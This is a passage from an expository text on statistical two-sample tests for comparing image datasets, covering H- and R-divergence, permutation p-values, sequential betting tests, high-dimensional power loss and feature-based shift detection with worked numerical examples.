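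Inacio and colleagues also compared random halves of the same CIFAR-10 category, with 2,500 images in each half and 90 retrainings. Most of the distances were near zero, but in three categories many were far from it. Randomness in training affects the distance between fitted models, so a large distance means little until we know what distances to expect when the datasets share a distribution. Inacio and colleagues therefore reshuffle the datasets and retrain the models to get a p-value.

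### H-divergence

One can also ask how much it costs to describe both datasets with a single model. Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making*, begin with a class of models M and a loss. They define the *H-entropy* of a distribution, H_M(p), as the lowest average loss on p that any model in M can reach. The simplest version of their *H-divergence* is

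D_H = H_M((p + q)/2) − ½ [H_M(p) + H_M(q)]

Here (p + q)/2 is the equal mixture, in which each point comes from A or B with probability one half. D_H cannot be negative, because a single model for both datasets cannot do better on average than the best model for each. It is zero exactly when some model in M is best for both. Other versions combine the two excess losses differently, for example by taking the larger one.

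If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and M contains every density, the H-entropy is the ordinary entropy and D_H is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

MMD comes from a squared loss. Suppose the model is a single number a and the loss is 4(x − a)². The best a is the mean, so the H-entropy is four times the variance. The variance of the mixture exceeds the average variance of the two datasets by a quarter of the squared difference between their means. D_H is therefore the squared difference between the means. Replacing x with a kernel's features gives the squared MMD.

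For example, suppose the loss is log loss, A is N(−1, 1), B is N(1, 1), and M contains every normal distribution. M contains an exact model of each dataset, with a loss of 1.419 nats. The mixture has mean 0 and variance 2, so its best model in M is N(0, 2), with a loss of 1.766 nats. D_H is the difference, ½ log 2, or 0.347 nats. If M contained every density, D_H would fall to about 0.337 nats, because M would then include the mixture's exact density, which fits better than N(0, 2).

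To estimate D_H from m points per dataset, Zhao and colleagues fit one model to A, one to B and one to a mixed sample of m points, tossing a coin for each point to decide whether to take it from A or B. They use only half of the data in the mixed sample so that all three models are fitted to the same number of points. They measure each loss on the same points that they fitted, and a model overfits less when it has more points. Using all 2m points would therefore raise the mixture's loss relative to the other two, and the estimate would tend to be positive even when A and B share a distribution.

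Their convergence proof also requires a bounded loss, but the log-likelihood is unbounded. They show that no method can estimate the Jensen–Shannon divergence reliably for every pair of distributions, and suggest capping the log-likelihood. Training a network isn't guaranteed to find the best fit, so they train all three models for the same number of steps and expect their shortfalls from the best fit to roughly cancel.

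### R-divergence

Zhao and Cao (2023), in *R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy*, object that H-divergence suffers from overfitting. A flexible network can reach a low loss on any small dataset, so the losses may look alike even when the datasets are very different. They fit one model h to the two datasets pooled and compare its average loss on each:

D_R = | average loss of h on A − average loss of h on B |

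Reshuffling the labels doesn't change the pooled data, so a single fit is enough for a whole permutation test. H-divergence, by contrast, requires new fits for each reshuffle.

But D_R is again the loss gap of a single model, and it can be zero even when the datasets differ. For N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), the Gaussian fitted to the pooled data is N(0, 2), and its average loss is 1.766 nats on both datasets. D_R is therefore zero, although the means are two standard deviations apart. A more flexible model would not help, because even the exact density of the mixture is symmetric about zero and gives the two mirror-image datasets equal average losses. Zhao and Cao write that fitting the pooled data ensures a non-zero estimate when the datasets differ, but in this example only sampling and training noise would make the estimate non-zero.

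The table compares the statistics, in nats, for four pairs of normal distributions. The loss gap and T use exact densities, while H-divergence and R-divergence use the best single normal distribution.

| A | B | One-model loss gap | Two-model T | H-divergence | R-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(0.5, 1) | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.030 | 0 |
| N(0, 1) | N(0, 0.25) | −0.375 | 1.125 | 0.112 | 0.600 |
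| N(0, 1) | N(0.6, 0.64) | 0 | 0.563 | 0.064 | 0.198 |
| N(−1, 1) | N(1, 1) | 2.000 | 4.000 | 0.347 | 0 |

R-divergence misses both pure shifts of the mean but responds strongly to changes in spread. T and H-divergence are positive in every row. A larger number in one column than another does not mean more power, because the statistics also differ in noise.

### Experiments with generative losses

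Zhao and colleagues found that, on an MNIST benchmark, the H-divergence test rejected in every trial at the smallest sample size, 200. MMD with a learned kernel rejected in about 56% of trials at that size and needed a sample size of 600 to reject every time.

Zhao and Cao reran the comparison with their R-divergence test, using VAEs for MNIST and kernel density estimates for three benchmarks with fewer dimensions. On MNIST, both tests rejected every time. On HIGGS, a set of simulated particle collisions, the H-divergence test had a power of 24% with 1,000 points per dataset, 68.5% with 3,000 and 93% with 5,000. The R-divergence test had a power of 100% at every size. MMD with a learned kernel had a power of 11% with 1,000 points.

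They attribute their advantage to overfitting, and report VAE losses on MNIST in support. The pooled VAE had average losses of 144.1 on one dataset and 99.6 on the other, a gap of 44.5. VAEs fitted separately had losses of 111.7 and 118.9, a gap of only 7.2. The H-divergence compares the mixture's loss with the separate losses, so it is not this second gap. The pooled VAE's loss averages 121.9 over the two datasets and the separate VAEs' losses average 115.3, a difference of about 6.5.

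The pooled VAE also fitted the second dataset better than the VAE trained on that dataset alone, with a loss of 99.6 against 118.9. This could not happen if each VAE had reached the lowest possible loss on its own training points. The losses therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the distributions.

Another result makes the power figures harder to interpret. In experiments with classifiers, Zhao and Cao compared photographs with slightly corrupted copies, using four kinds of corruption on each of two image collections. At the mildest level, they reported a power of exactly zero for both tests in all eight cases. A permutation test with a 5% false-alarm rate should reject about 5% of the time even with no corruption, and the chance that it never rejects in 100 trials, their usual number, is under 1%. The zeros suggest that the tests did not run at their stated 5% rate, although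 rejecting too rarely is a safer error than rejecting too often. A jump from 24% to 100% on HIGGS would be more convincing alongside a measured false-alarm rate on matching datasets.

### How the model class decides what a test can see

Each of these statistics depends on what the models can represent. Let A be N(0, 1), and let B have two narrow peaks at −0.95 and 0.95, each with variance 0.0975, so that B also has mean 0 and variance 1. If the class contains only single normal distributions, the best model for A, for B and for the mixture is N(0, 1). The two-model statistic, H-divergence and R-divergence are then all zero, and more data would not help. But the KL divergence from B to A is about 0.47 nats, and fitting a model with two peaks would easily reveal the difference.

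Zhao and colleagues treat this dependence as an advantage, because it lets people choose which differences count. They compared the weather of 1981–1999 with that of 2000–2019. Their "model" was a choice of crop, and the loss was based on its yield. The divergence is the extra loss from growing one crop throughout instead of choosing a crop for each period. A change in the weather doesn't count as a difference if the best crop stays the same.

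Zhao and Cao likewise expect two datasets to match for some models and differ for others. They compared CIFAR-10 with a corrupted copy, using 5,000 images per dataset and a classification loss. Across four network designs, the power of the R-divergence test ranged from 65%, for a vision transformer, to 84%. They suggest that the transformer responds more to shapes, which the corruption mostly leaves intact, than to textures.

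A larger model class can represent more kinds of difference but has more parameters to estimate. In the 100-coordinate example, suppose the models estimate only the first coordinate's mean and fix the other 99 means at common values. The test would then have 94% power, as it does with the exact densities, but it could not detect a shift in any other coordinate.

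## How does a permutation test produce a valid p-value?

Even when two datasets share a distribution, their average scores are almost never exactly equal. To interpret the two-model statistic T, we need to know how large it tends to be by chance alone. That depends on the datasets and the fitted models, and no general formula gives it. A permutation test estimates it from the data by reshuffling the dataset labels and recomputing T many times. According to *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010), the statistician Ronald Fisher described the idea in 1935, assuming that one would go through every possible reshuffle. In 1957 Meyer Dwass examined using a random subset instead, which is how most people run the test today.

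### The algorithm

Suppose that we have fitted a model to one part of each dataset and computed the score s(x) of every held-out image. The test then has five steps:

1. Compute T, the average score in A minus the average score in B.
2. Pool the scores and remove their labels.
3. Deal the labels out again at random, keeping the number of As and Bs the same, and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are R shuffled values, T₁ to T_R.
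5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as T, and compute

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T_r ≥ T) / (R + 1)

A two-sided test compares absolute values instead. Each shuffle reuses the same scores, so running thousands takes little time. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the statistic can be any function of the data, such as a difference between medians.

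Suppose the held-out scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for A and 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2 for B, so that T is 0.533. We can list all 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores get the label A. Besides the observed choice, only 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 gives a statistic at least as large as T, at 0.6. Two of the 20 choices therefore count, and the one-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. We don't add one for the observed choice because the list already includes it.

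If the three highest scores had all been in A, the p-value would have been 1/20, or 0.05, the smallest possible with three scores per group. In a two-sided test, swapping all the labels gives a statistic of the same size, so the smallest p-value is 0.10 and the test can never reject at the 5% level. With 100 scores per group, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to assign the labels, which is too many to enumerate, so we have to sample them.

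### Why the p-value is valid

The proof rests on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. English and colleagues give a version of it for scores from trained networks, which goes roughly as follows:

1. After training, the score is a fixed function. If the datasets share a distribution, the held-out scores are independent draws from one distribution, whichever dataset they came from. They are therefore exchangeable.
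2. Imagine that someone had secretly shuffled the scores before we computed T. Because the scores are exchangeable, this would not change the distribution of the results. But T would then come from a random shuffle, just like T₁ to T_R, since shuffling a shuffled list gives another random shuffle.
3. So T is one of R + 1 values that all arise in the same way, and it is equally likely to have any rank among them.
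4. With 999 shuffles, p can be 0.05 or less only if T is among the 50 largest of 1,000 values. The chance of this is at most 5%. Ties only make p larger, so they cannot add false alarms.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Randomly dividing one collection of images into a training set and a test set, image by image, makes the training and test labels exchangeable, no matter how the images were collected.

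Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, add the condition that the allowed reshuffles must form a group in the mathematical sense. This means that leaving the data unchanged is allowed, every allowed reshuffle can be undone by an allowed reshuffle, and doing two in a row is equivalent to another allowed one. The set of all permutations meets this condition, but the set of "balanced" permutations, in which each new sample takes half of its members from each old sample, does not. Several researchers have used balanced permutations because they look fair.

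With four scores per dataset, there are 36 balanced ways to regroup them, so the smallest possible p-value, counting the observed arrangement, is 1/37, or 2.7%. But if there are no ties, at least three of the 70 ways to assign the labels give a more extreme test statistic than all 36 of their own balanced regroupings. So when the datasets share a distribution, the test returns its smallest p-value at least 4.3% of the time.

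### The added one

The added one counts the observed arrangement, which is one of the R + 1 equally likely ones. Many people leave it out and report the share of shuffles that reach T. Phipson and Smyth show that, without the added one, the false-alarm rate for R shuffles and a threshold α is (⌊Rα⌋ + 1)/(R + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At a 5% threshold, this is 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.1% with 1,000.

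The error is small for a single test with many shuffles, but it can be serious across many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. Even if no gene differed between the groups, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, which would still be zero after any correction for multiple testing.

*PT-MMD* (Potapov, Colbert and colleagues, 2019) seems to make the same mistake when comparing real images with generated ones. It describes using 250 shuffles, so the smallest valid p-value would be 1/251, or about 0.004, but it reports an average p-value of 0.00268 for one generator.

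A 5% test needs at least 19 shuffles. With more shuffles, the result depends less on which ones are drawn. Even with 999 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.007.

### Refitting for every shuffle or fitting once

The algorithm above uses part of the data only for training. Another option is to use all the data for both training and testing, shuffling all the labels repeatedly and refitting the models and recomputing the statistic after each shuffle. *The Classification Permutation Test* (Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov, 2016) does this with a classifier, using its accuracy on its own training data as the statistic. Overfitting raises the accuracy for the shuffled labels as well as the original ones, so the comparison stays fair.

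They also used a standard likelihood-ratio test, which gets its p-value from a formula instead of from shuffling, to check whether a court had assigned 1,003 defendants to judges at random. At the 5% level, the test's false-alarm rate was between 5% and 7% with 22 coefficients in the model, and around 35% with 206.

Refitting generative models for every shuffle takes a lot of compute. Two models and 999 shuffles require 2,000 training runs, which would take more than two years on one machine at ten hours per run. Even the minimum of 19 shuffles requires 40 runs.

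Fitting the models once takes only two training runs. Badly fitted models still reduce only the test's power. The proof holds even if the score is inaccurate, as long as the same function scores every held-out image and none of those images were used in training.

Fitting the models only once requires splitting each dataset into training points and held-out points, so fewer points are available for the test. In the earlier example of two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.5, reducing the held-out points from 100 to 50 per dataset lowers the test's power from 94% to about 71%, even with exact densities. Holding out more points leaves fewer for training, which makes the models worse.

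*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) prefers refitting because it tests whether any classifier that beats chance can be learned, whereas fitting once tests only whether one particular classifier does. It gives no formal analysis of this and expects the practical difference to be small. Both designs control false alarms, so for large image models the extra computation that refitting requires seems to matter much more. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) has a similar choice in a different testing problem, where shuffling all the labels and shuffling only some of them are both valid. The partial shuffle takes less computation because it does not recompute the weights in the statistic.

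Some designs waste less data. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) uses a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random resample that leaves out about a third of the observations, so every observation gets a prediction from trees that did not see it. These predictions depend on one another in complicated ways, so the test gets its p-value by recomputing the errors for every reshuffled dataset. That much computation is practical for trees but rarely for image generators.

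In *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) instead use the held-out data in the part of training that needs no labels. They train an encoder, which compresses each observation into a short code, on all the data from both datasets. They then use only the training part for the later stage, which learns to separate the datasets. The encoder would be the same whichever held-out observations carried the label A, so shuffling those labels still gives a valid p-value. This holds only if the labels don't leak in some other way, for example by feeding the encoder all of A before all of B.

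### Paired data and sign flips

Sometimes each observation in A has a partner in B, as when an old and a new camera photograph the same streets. Partners tend to have similar scores, so T varies less by chance than it would for unrelated photographs. If the correlation between partners is 0.8, pooling and shuffling all the scores makes the spread of T about 2.2 times too wide, and the test loses much of its power.

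We can instead compute the difference d = s(x) − s(y) for each pair. If the choice of camera has no effect, swapping the partners leaves the distribution of the pair unchanged but reverses the sign of d. So we toss a coin for each pair, flip the sign of d if it lands heads, and recompute the average. Repeating this many times gives a p-value by the same formula, including the added one. Sign flips also form a group, so the same proof applies. With five pairs there are 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 3.1%. With four pairs it is 6.25%, which is too large to reject at the 5% level.

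*Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses sign flips even though its two samples are independent. It pairs the observations and uses a flow model to compute a score for each pair, which changes sign when the two observations are swapped. It computes all the scores in one pass over the held-out pairs and reuses them in every round of flips. The test is one-sided because training is designed to make the average score positive. It still requires splitting the data, which the paper lists as a current limitation.

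### When the scores are not exchangeable

The guarantee fails if the scores of A and B differ systematically even when the distributions match. The most obvious cause is scoring images that a model was trained on. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, this gave T an average of 2 nats even for matching datasets, and shuffling the scores without refitting the models would not reproduce that gap. Scoring only held-out images fixes the problem, as does refitting the models for every shuffle. Downloaded models can have the same problem, because their developers may have trained them on images that a later user counts as held out.

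Near-duplicates can cause the same problem less visibly. Suppose that 5% of the held-out images in each dataset are near-copies of images in its own training part, and that each copy scores 500 bits more typical of its own dataset than it otherwise would. This adds 50 bits to T. If the other scores have a standard deviation of 100 bits, the shuffled values for 1,000 images per dataset have a standard deviation of only about 7 bits, so the test would nearly always reject. An analyst can prevent this by finding near-duplicates before splitting each dataset, then keeping one copy or putting all of them in the same part. Duplicates don't cause this problem if the two datasets come from randomly dividing one collection, because a copy is then equally likely to end up in either dataset.

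Crops from the same photograph tend to get similar scores, even if the models never saw the photograph, so 1,000 crops from 100 photographs contain much less information than 1,000 separate photographs. Shuffling the crops individually therefore makes T look more precise than it is. With ten crops per photograph and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of about 40%.

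To fix this, we shuffle labels by photograph, so all crops from one photograph share a label. We also split the data for training by photograph. The number of photographs then limits how small the p-value can be. With three photographs per dataset, the smallest one-sided p-value is 0.05, even if each photograph supplies a thousand crops.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov instead shuffle labels within blocks, which is useful when the datasets differ in a known way and we want to test for any other difference. For example, both datasets might contain photographs from the same ten cities but in different proportions. Shuffling labels only among photographs from the same city keeps each dataset's mix of cities fixed, so a difference in that mix cannot cause a rejection.

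Data ordered in time have both problems. Neighbouring frames are near-duplicates, and a run of frames shares its weather and traffic. If each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, shuffling single frames gives a false-alarm rate of about 65% in a long recording. The usual fix is to shuffle long blocks, such as whole days or weeks, and to leave a gap between the training and held-out periods. The test is then only approximate, because adjacent blocks remain slightly dependent, and it works badly with few blocks.

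The scoring procedure can also break exchangeability. Likelihood estimates for VAEs and diffusion models often use random noise, which English and colleagues require to be independent across images and generated without regard to the labels. If someone averages over 100 noise draws for A but only 10 for B, the scores can differ for that reason alone. Pooling the images first and scoring them all the same way prevents this.

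Choosing which result to report after seeing the scores can also break the guarantee. If someone tries 20 independent statistics on datasets that share a distribution and reports the smallest p-value, it will be below 0.05 about 64% of the time. Trying several training runs or random splits and keeping the best has a similar effect. One fix is to choose the statistic using only the training part of the data. Another is to use the largest of the 20 standardized statistics as the test statistic, taking the maximum again for every shuffle. Dividing the threshold by 20 also works, but reaching the new threshold of 0.0025 takes at least 399 shuffles. For several random splits, twice the average p-value is a valid p-value.

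### Monitoring a stream

Suppose the car company collects photographs from two cameras and reruns an ordinary test on all of them after each new batch. If the cameras match and the batches are equal in size, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 19% after ten looks, and it approaches 100% if the company never stops. For ten planned looks, the company can require a p-value of at most 0.005 each time. For open-ended monitoring, it needs a test that controls the false-alarm rate no matter when the company stops. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) calls such tests anytime-valid.

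The split likelihood-ratio test from *Universal Inference* (2019) is an alternative that needs no shuffling. We fit separate models to A and B on one half of the data and compute the likelihood of the other half under them. We then divide this by the highest likelihood that any single density in the model class, shared by A and B, gives that other half. We reject the hypothesis that A and B share a distribution if the ratio exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test.

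If the datasets share a distribution and the model class contains its density, the denominator is at least as large as the likelihood under the true density. Dividing by that true likelihood would give a ratio that averages 1, so the actual ratio averages at most 1. Because the ratio is also never negative, it can exceed 20 at most one time in 20. On a stream, we can keep updating the separate models, as long as each observation's likelihood comes from models fitted only to earlier observations.

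This argument can fail for neural networks because the model class may not contain the true density and training rarely finds the highest likelihood. *Universal Inference* proves that an upper bound on the highest likelihood is enough for a valid test, but a trained network gives a lower bound, which makes the ratio too large and can cause false alarms. A permutation test remains valid even if the model class is wrong or training is imperfect.

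The split test can also lose power. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) says it is not obvious that the test's power is competitive. For the two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.5, the split test has about 78% power with 100 held-out points per dataset, even if we know the exact means for the numerator and all the variances. The permutation test has 94%. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) gives a more powerful version of the split test that multiplies the threshold by a random number between 0 and 1. This version is still valid, but two people with the same data may reach different conclusions.

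Betting tests don't require finding the highest likelihood. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) develops them for comparing two samples. To compare the two cameras, we can start with a wealth of 1 and take one new photograph from each camera at each step. We convert the difference between the photographs' scores to a number d between −1 and 1, in a way that treats the cameras symmetrically, and multiply our wealth by 1 + λd, where λ is the fraction we stake. If the cameras match, d averages zero regardless of earlier results, so no strategy can make our wealth grow on average.

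*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) explains that we can reject as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at 20 would profit on average. If the cameras differ so that d is 1 for 60% of pairs and −1 for the rest, betting 20% of the wealth on each pair brings it to 20 after about 150 pairs.

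The models and the stake may depend on all earlier pairs, so each photograph can be used first for testing and then for training. The photographs also don't have to come from one fixed distribution. If the seasons change for both cameras together, d still averages zero. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* extends its tests to distributions that vary over time, which ordinary permutation tests generally cannot handle.

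A test that can stop at any time usually has less power than one planned for a single sample size. But *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026), which designs bets for a fixed deadline, reports a result by Koning and Van Meer that this loss is sometimes avoidable. Their method tracks the probability, given the data so far and assuming that the distributions match, that the planned test will reject at the end. This probability starts at 5% and behaves like wealth in a fair game. When it reaches 100%, the rest of the data cannot change the outcome, so we can reject early without losing power. However, this probability is not always tractable to compute.

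## Why are high-dimensional images hard to compare?

A permutation test keeps false alarms rare whatever the data look like, but it can still miss a real difference. Differences are much harder to detect between sets of images than between sets of single numbers. A small colour photograph holds 3,072 values, so two datasets can differ in a huge number of ways, and if they differ in only a few values, chance variation in the rest can hide the difference.

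### The curse of dimensionality

In a kernel density estimate, which averages small bumps placed on the observations, wide bumps blur the shape of the density, while narrow ones leave most places with hardly any observations nearby. Chen (2025), in *Lecture 6*, works out the best compromise for n observations in d dimensions. If the density is twice differentiable and the bumps have width h, the squared bias grows as h⁴. The variance grows as 1/(nhᵈ), because a region of width h has a volume proportional to hᵈ. Balancing the two gives a squared error proportional to

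n^(−4/(4+d))

In one dimension, the error scales as n^(−0.8), so halving it takes about 2.4 times as much data. With 3,072 dimensions, the exponent is −0.0013, and halving the error takes about 10²³¹ times as much data. Taken literally, the formula implies that the error with 50,000 images is only 1.4% lower than with one.

The lecture notes *The curse of dimensionality* use the same formula to calculate how many observations are needed to match the accuracy of 100 observations in one dimension. It takes 631 in three dimensions and 63,096 in eight. In 3,072 dimensions, the number would have 1,231 digits.

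Neural networks cannot avoid this slow convergence if the density is assumed only to be smooth. Balakrishnan (2016) gives n^(−2β/(2β+d)) as the best rate any method can reach for a density with β derivatives, given n samples in d dimensions. Recovering a rate of n^(−0.8) in 3,072 dimensions would require a density with 6,144 derivatives.

### Structure in natural images

These rates describe the worst case among all smooth densities, including those in which all 3,072 values vary freely. Photographs are much more constrained, since a pixel usually resembles its neighbours and most combinations of values look like static. Many researchers think images lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. The dimension of that surface is the *intrinsic dimension* of the data.

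Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. These distances tend to be more similar when there are more dimensions. The estimates were 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10, 9 to 19 for SVHN and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. To check the method, they applied it to artificial images made from 10 freely varying inputs, and the estimates were around 10. But *3L-D* (2026), which uses the same kind of estimate, warns that it tends to be too low in high dimensions and is sensitive to noise.

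With 26 dimensions instead of 3,072, Chen's formula requires about 180 times as much data to halve the error, which is still a lot but no longer absurd. Generative models seem to benefit from low intrinsic dimension. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), theoretical results suggest that diffusion models adapt to the intrinsic dimension without having it specified. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, 2026) proves that, with suitable settings, a diffusion model's error falls roughly as n^(−1/k), where k is a version of the intrinsic dimension. The error is how far one would have to move probability to turn the model's distribution into the true one.

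Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, argue that distant parts of an image tell us little about each other once we know what lies between them. Among greyscale CIFAR-10 images with similar values at one pixel, they found that a neighbouring pixel was almost uncorrelated with one a few places away from it. If this independence holds, the best error rate depends on the size of the largest patch of directly related pixels, not on the size of the image.

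Neither theory fully explains why image models do so well. Halving the error still requires 67 million times as much data at Chakraborty and colleagues' rate when the intrinsic dimension is 26. It requires about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much at the best rate in Vandermeulen and colleagues' theory when the patches are 7 by 7 pixels.

### How the power of kernel and distance tests falls

Tests based on MMD or on distances between observations can lose power as the dimension grows. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that the true MMD can shrink as dimensions are added, until it is too small to distinguish from zero. Some statisticians had believed that these tests worked well in high dimensions, because a two-sample test doesn't have to estimate a whole density and because the error in estimating MMD does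 not grow with the dimension.

They also point out that one can get the result one wants from a simulation by choosing how the difference between the distributions changes with the dimension. If two normal distributions have variance 1 in every coordinate and means that differ by 1 in every coordinate, the KL divergence between them is d/2 in d dimensions, so each added dimension makes the problem easier. Earlier experiments of this kind had found that power hardly fell as the dimension grew. If the means instead differ by 1 in only one coordinate, the KL divergence is ½ in any number of dimensions. Reddi and colleagues call an alternative whose KL divergence stays constant as the dimension grows a *fair alternative*.

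Against fair alternatives, power fell as dimension increased for every kernel width tested. Calculations for the two normal distributions show that the squared MMD shrinks at best in proportion to 1/d, where d is the dimension, and exponentially fast if the kernel is too narrow. A common rule sets the kernel width to the median distance between observations. This width was the best of those tested for normal distributions, but it made the squared MMD shrink exponentially for Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails.

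Suppose two datasets differ only by a shift in the mean of one coordinate. With 3,072 coordinates, the squared distance between two observations from the same dataset averages 6,144, with a standard deviation of about 157. For observations from different datasets, the average is 6,145. If we test for a difference using the squared distance between the two sample means, with 100 observations per dataset, the power is nearly 100% in one dimension, about 90% in 100 dimensions and about 16% in 3,072. A test that used only the shifted coordinate would detect the difference almost every time.

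More data can compensate for high dimension. *On the High Dimensional Power of a Linear-Time Two Sample Test*, by the same group, proves that the power of a faster version of the MMD test approaches 100% if the number of observations grows faster than the dimension and the shift in the mean stays constant relative to the noise. The simulations also used mostly independent coordinates, unlike the pixels of a photograph. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) proves that if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, the power of a kernel test depends on the dimension of that surface. So a kernel test will not necessarily fail just because a photograph has 3,072 values.

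### What pixel distances measure

Pixel distances also correspond poorly to what an image shows. Suppose each value in a 32 by 32 colour image lies between 0 and 1. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 moves it 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. Adding a pedestrian who changes each value in an 8 by 8 patch by 0.3 moves it only about 4.2.

Alignment matters just as much. If an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, but every value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The distance between the two versions is about 55, the largest possible and twice the distance from the original to a flat grey image.

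A test based on pixel distances therefore responds mostly to lighting and framing. If the car company's later photographs were a little darker, such a test might easily detect that and still miss a change in how many pedestrians they show.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

The usual remedy is to convert each image to a short list of numbers, often called *features*, and compare those. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, keeping 32 that include the shifted one raises the power from about 16% to about 99%. But if the shifted coordinate is among the 3,040 we discard, the test rejects only 5% of the time, its false-alarm rate, however much data we have.

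Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, keeps the directions in which the training images vary most. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, 32 directions accounted for roughly 80% of the variance of CIFAR-10. But random noise added equally in all 3,072 directions has only about 1% of its variance within those 32. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that shifts that dimensionality reduction hides completely are very rare unless someone creates them deliberately.

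They compared several ways of reducing images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. PCA, random projections, and trained and untrained autoencoders each reduced an image to 32 numbers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. They also used a classifier trained on the original labels, taking either its probabilities for the ten classes or only its predicted class. They also trained a *domain classifier* to tell the two datasets apart and checked whether it beat chance on held-out data.

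For most reductions, they tested each number separately with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and divided the 5% threshold by the number of tests. As an alternative, they tested all the numbers together with MMD. They changed 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images by adding noise, by rotating, moving and zooming them, or by making small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. In other runs they removed images of one class. The table shows how often the tests detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

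| Features | Test | 10 test images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | One per value | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| PCA | One per value | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | One per value | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Trained autoencoder | One per value | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Class probabilities | One per value | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
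| Domain classifier | Accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

The class probabilities did best overall. PCA and random projections did little better than raw pixels with 100 or more images, so reducing dimensions is not enough to make a test powerful. The information the features keep also matters. Reducing the class probabilities to a single predicted class discards the classifier's confidence, and detection at 1,000 images fell from 70% to 46%. The domain classifier did badly with few images, partly because it needs half of them for training.

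The best reduction also depended on the shift. The next table compares separate tests of each class probability with the untrained autoencoder and MMD.

| Shift | Class probabilities: 100 images | 1,000 images | Untrained autoencoder: 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 70% | 100% |
| Faint noise | 3% | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 40% | 70% |
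| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 27% | 40% |
| Removing images of one class | 7% | 40% | 13% | 30% |

The autoencoder was better at detecting strong noise, while the class probabilities were much better at detecting adversarial changes. Even with 10,000 images, the class probabilities detected the faint noise only 10% of the time. With 100 images, both methods always detected a combination of image changes and the removal of every class but one. Most of these rates come from about 30 runs (two datasets, three fractions of changed images and five random splits), so small differences between them mean little.

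A classifier's final probabilities discard much of what its earlier layers compute. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) use those earlier layers. They record how strongly each connection in a layer responds to an image and measure how far this pattern is from the average pattern for each class. With the same statistical test, they found that these distances detected covariate shift better than the class probabilities did, often by a wide margin. They expected little improvement for label shift, since the class probabilities already summarize the network's information about the labels.

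### Fréchet Inception Distance

The best-known comparison of image features is the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which researchers mostly use to judge generated images. It passes every image through Inception v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and takes 2,048 numbers from a late layer. It then fits one multivariate normal distribution to the features of each dataset and computes a squared distance between the two:

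FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

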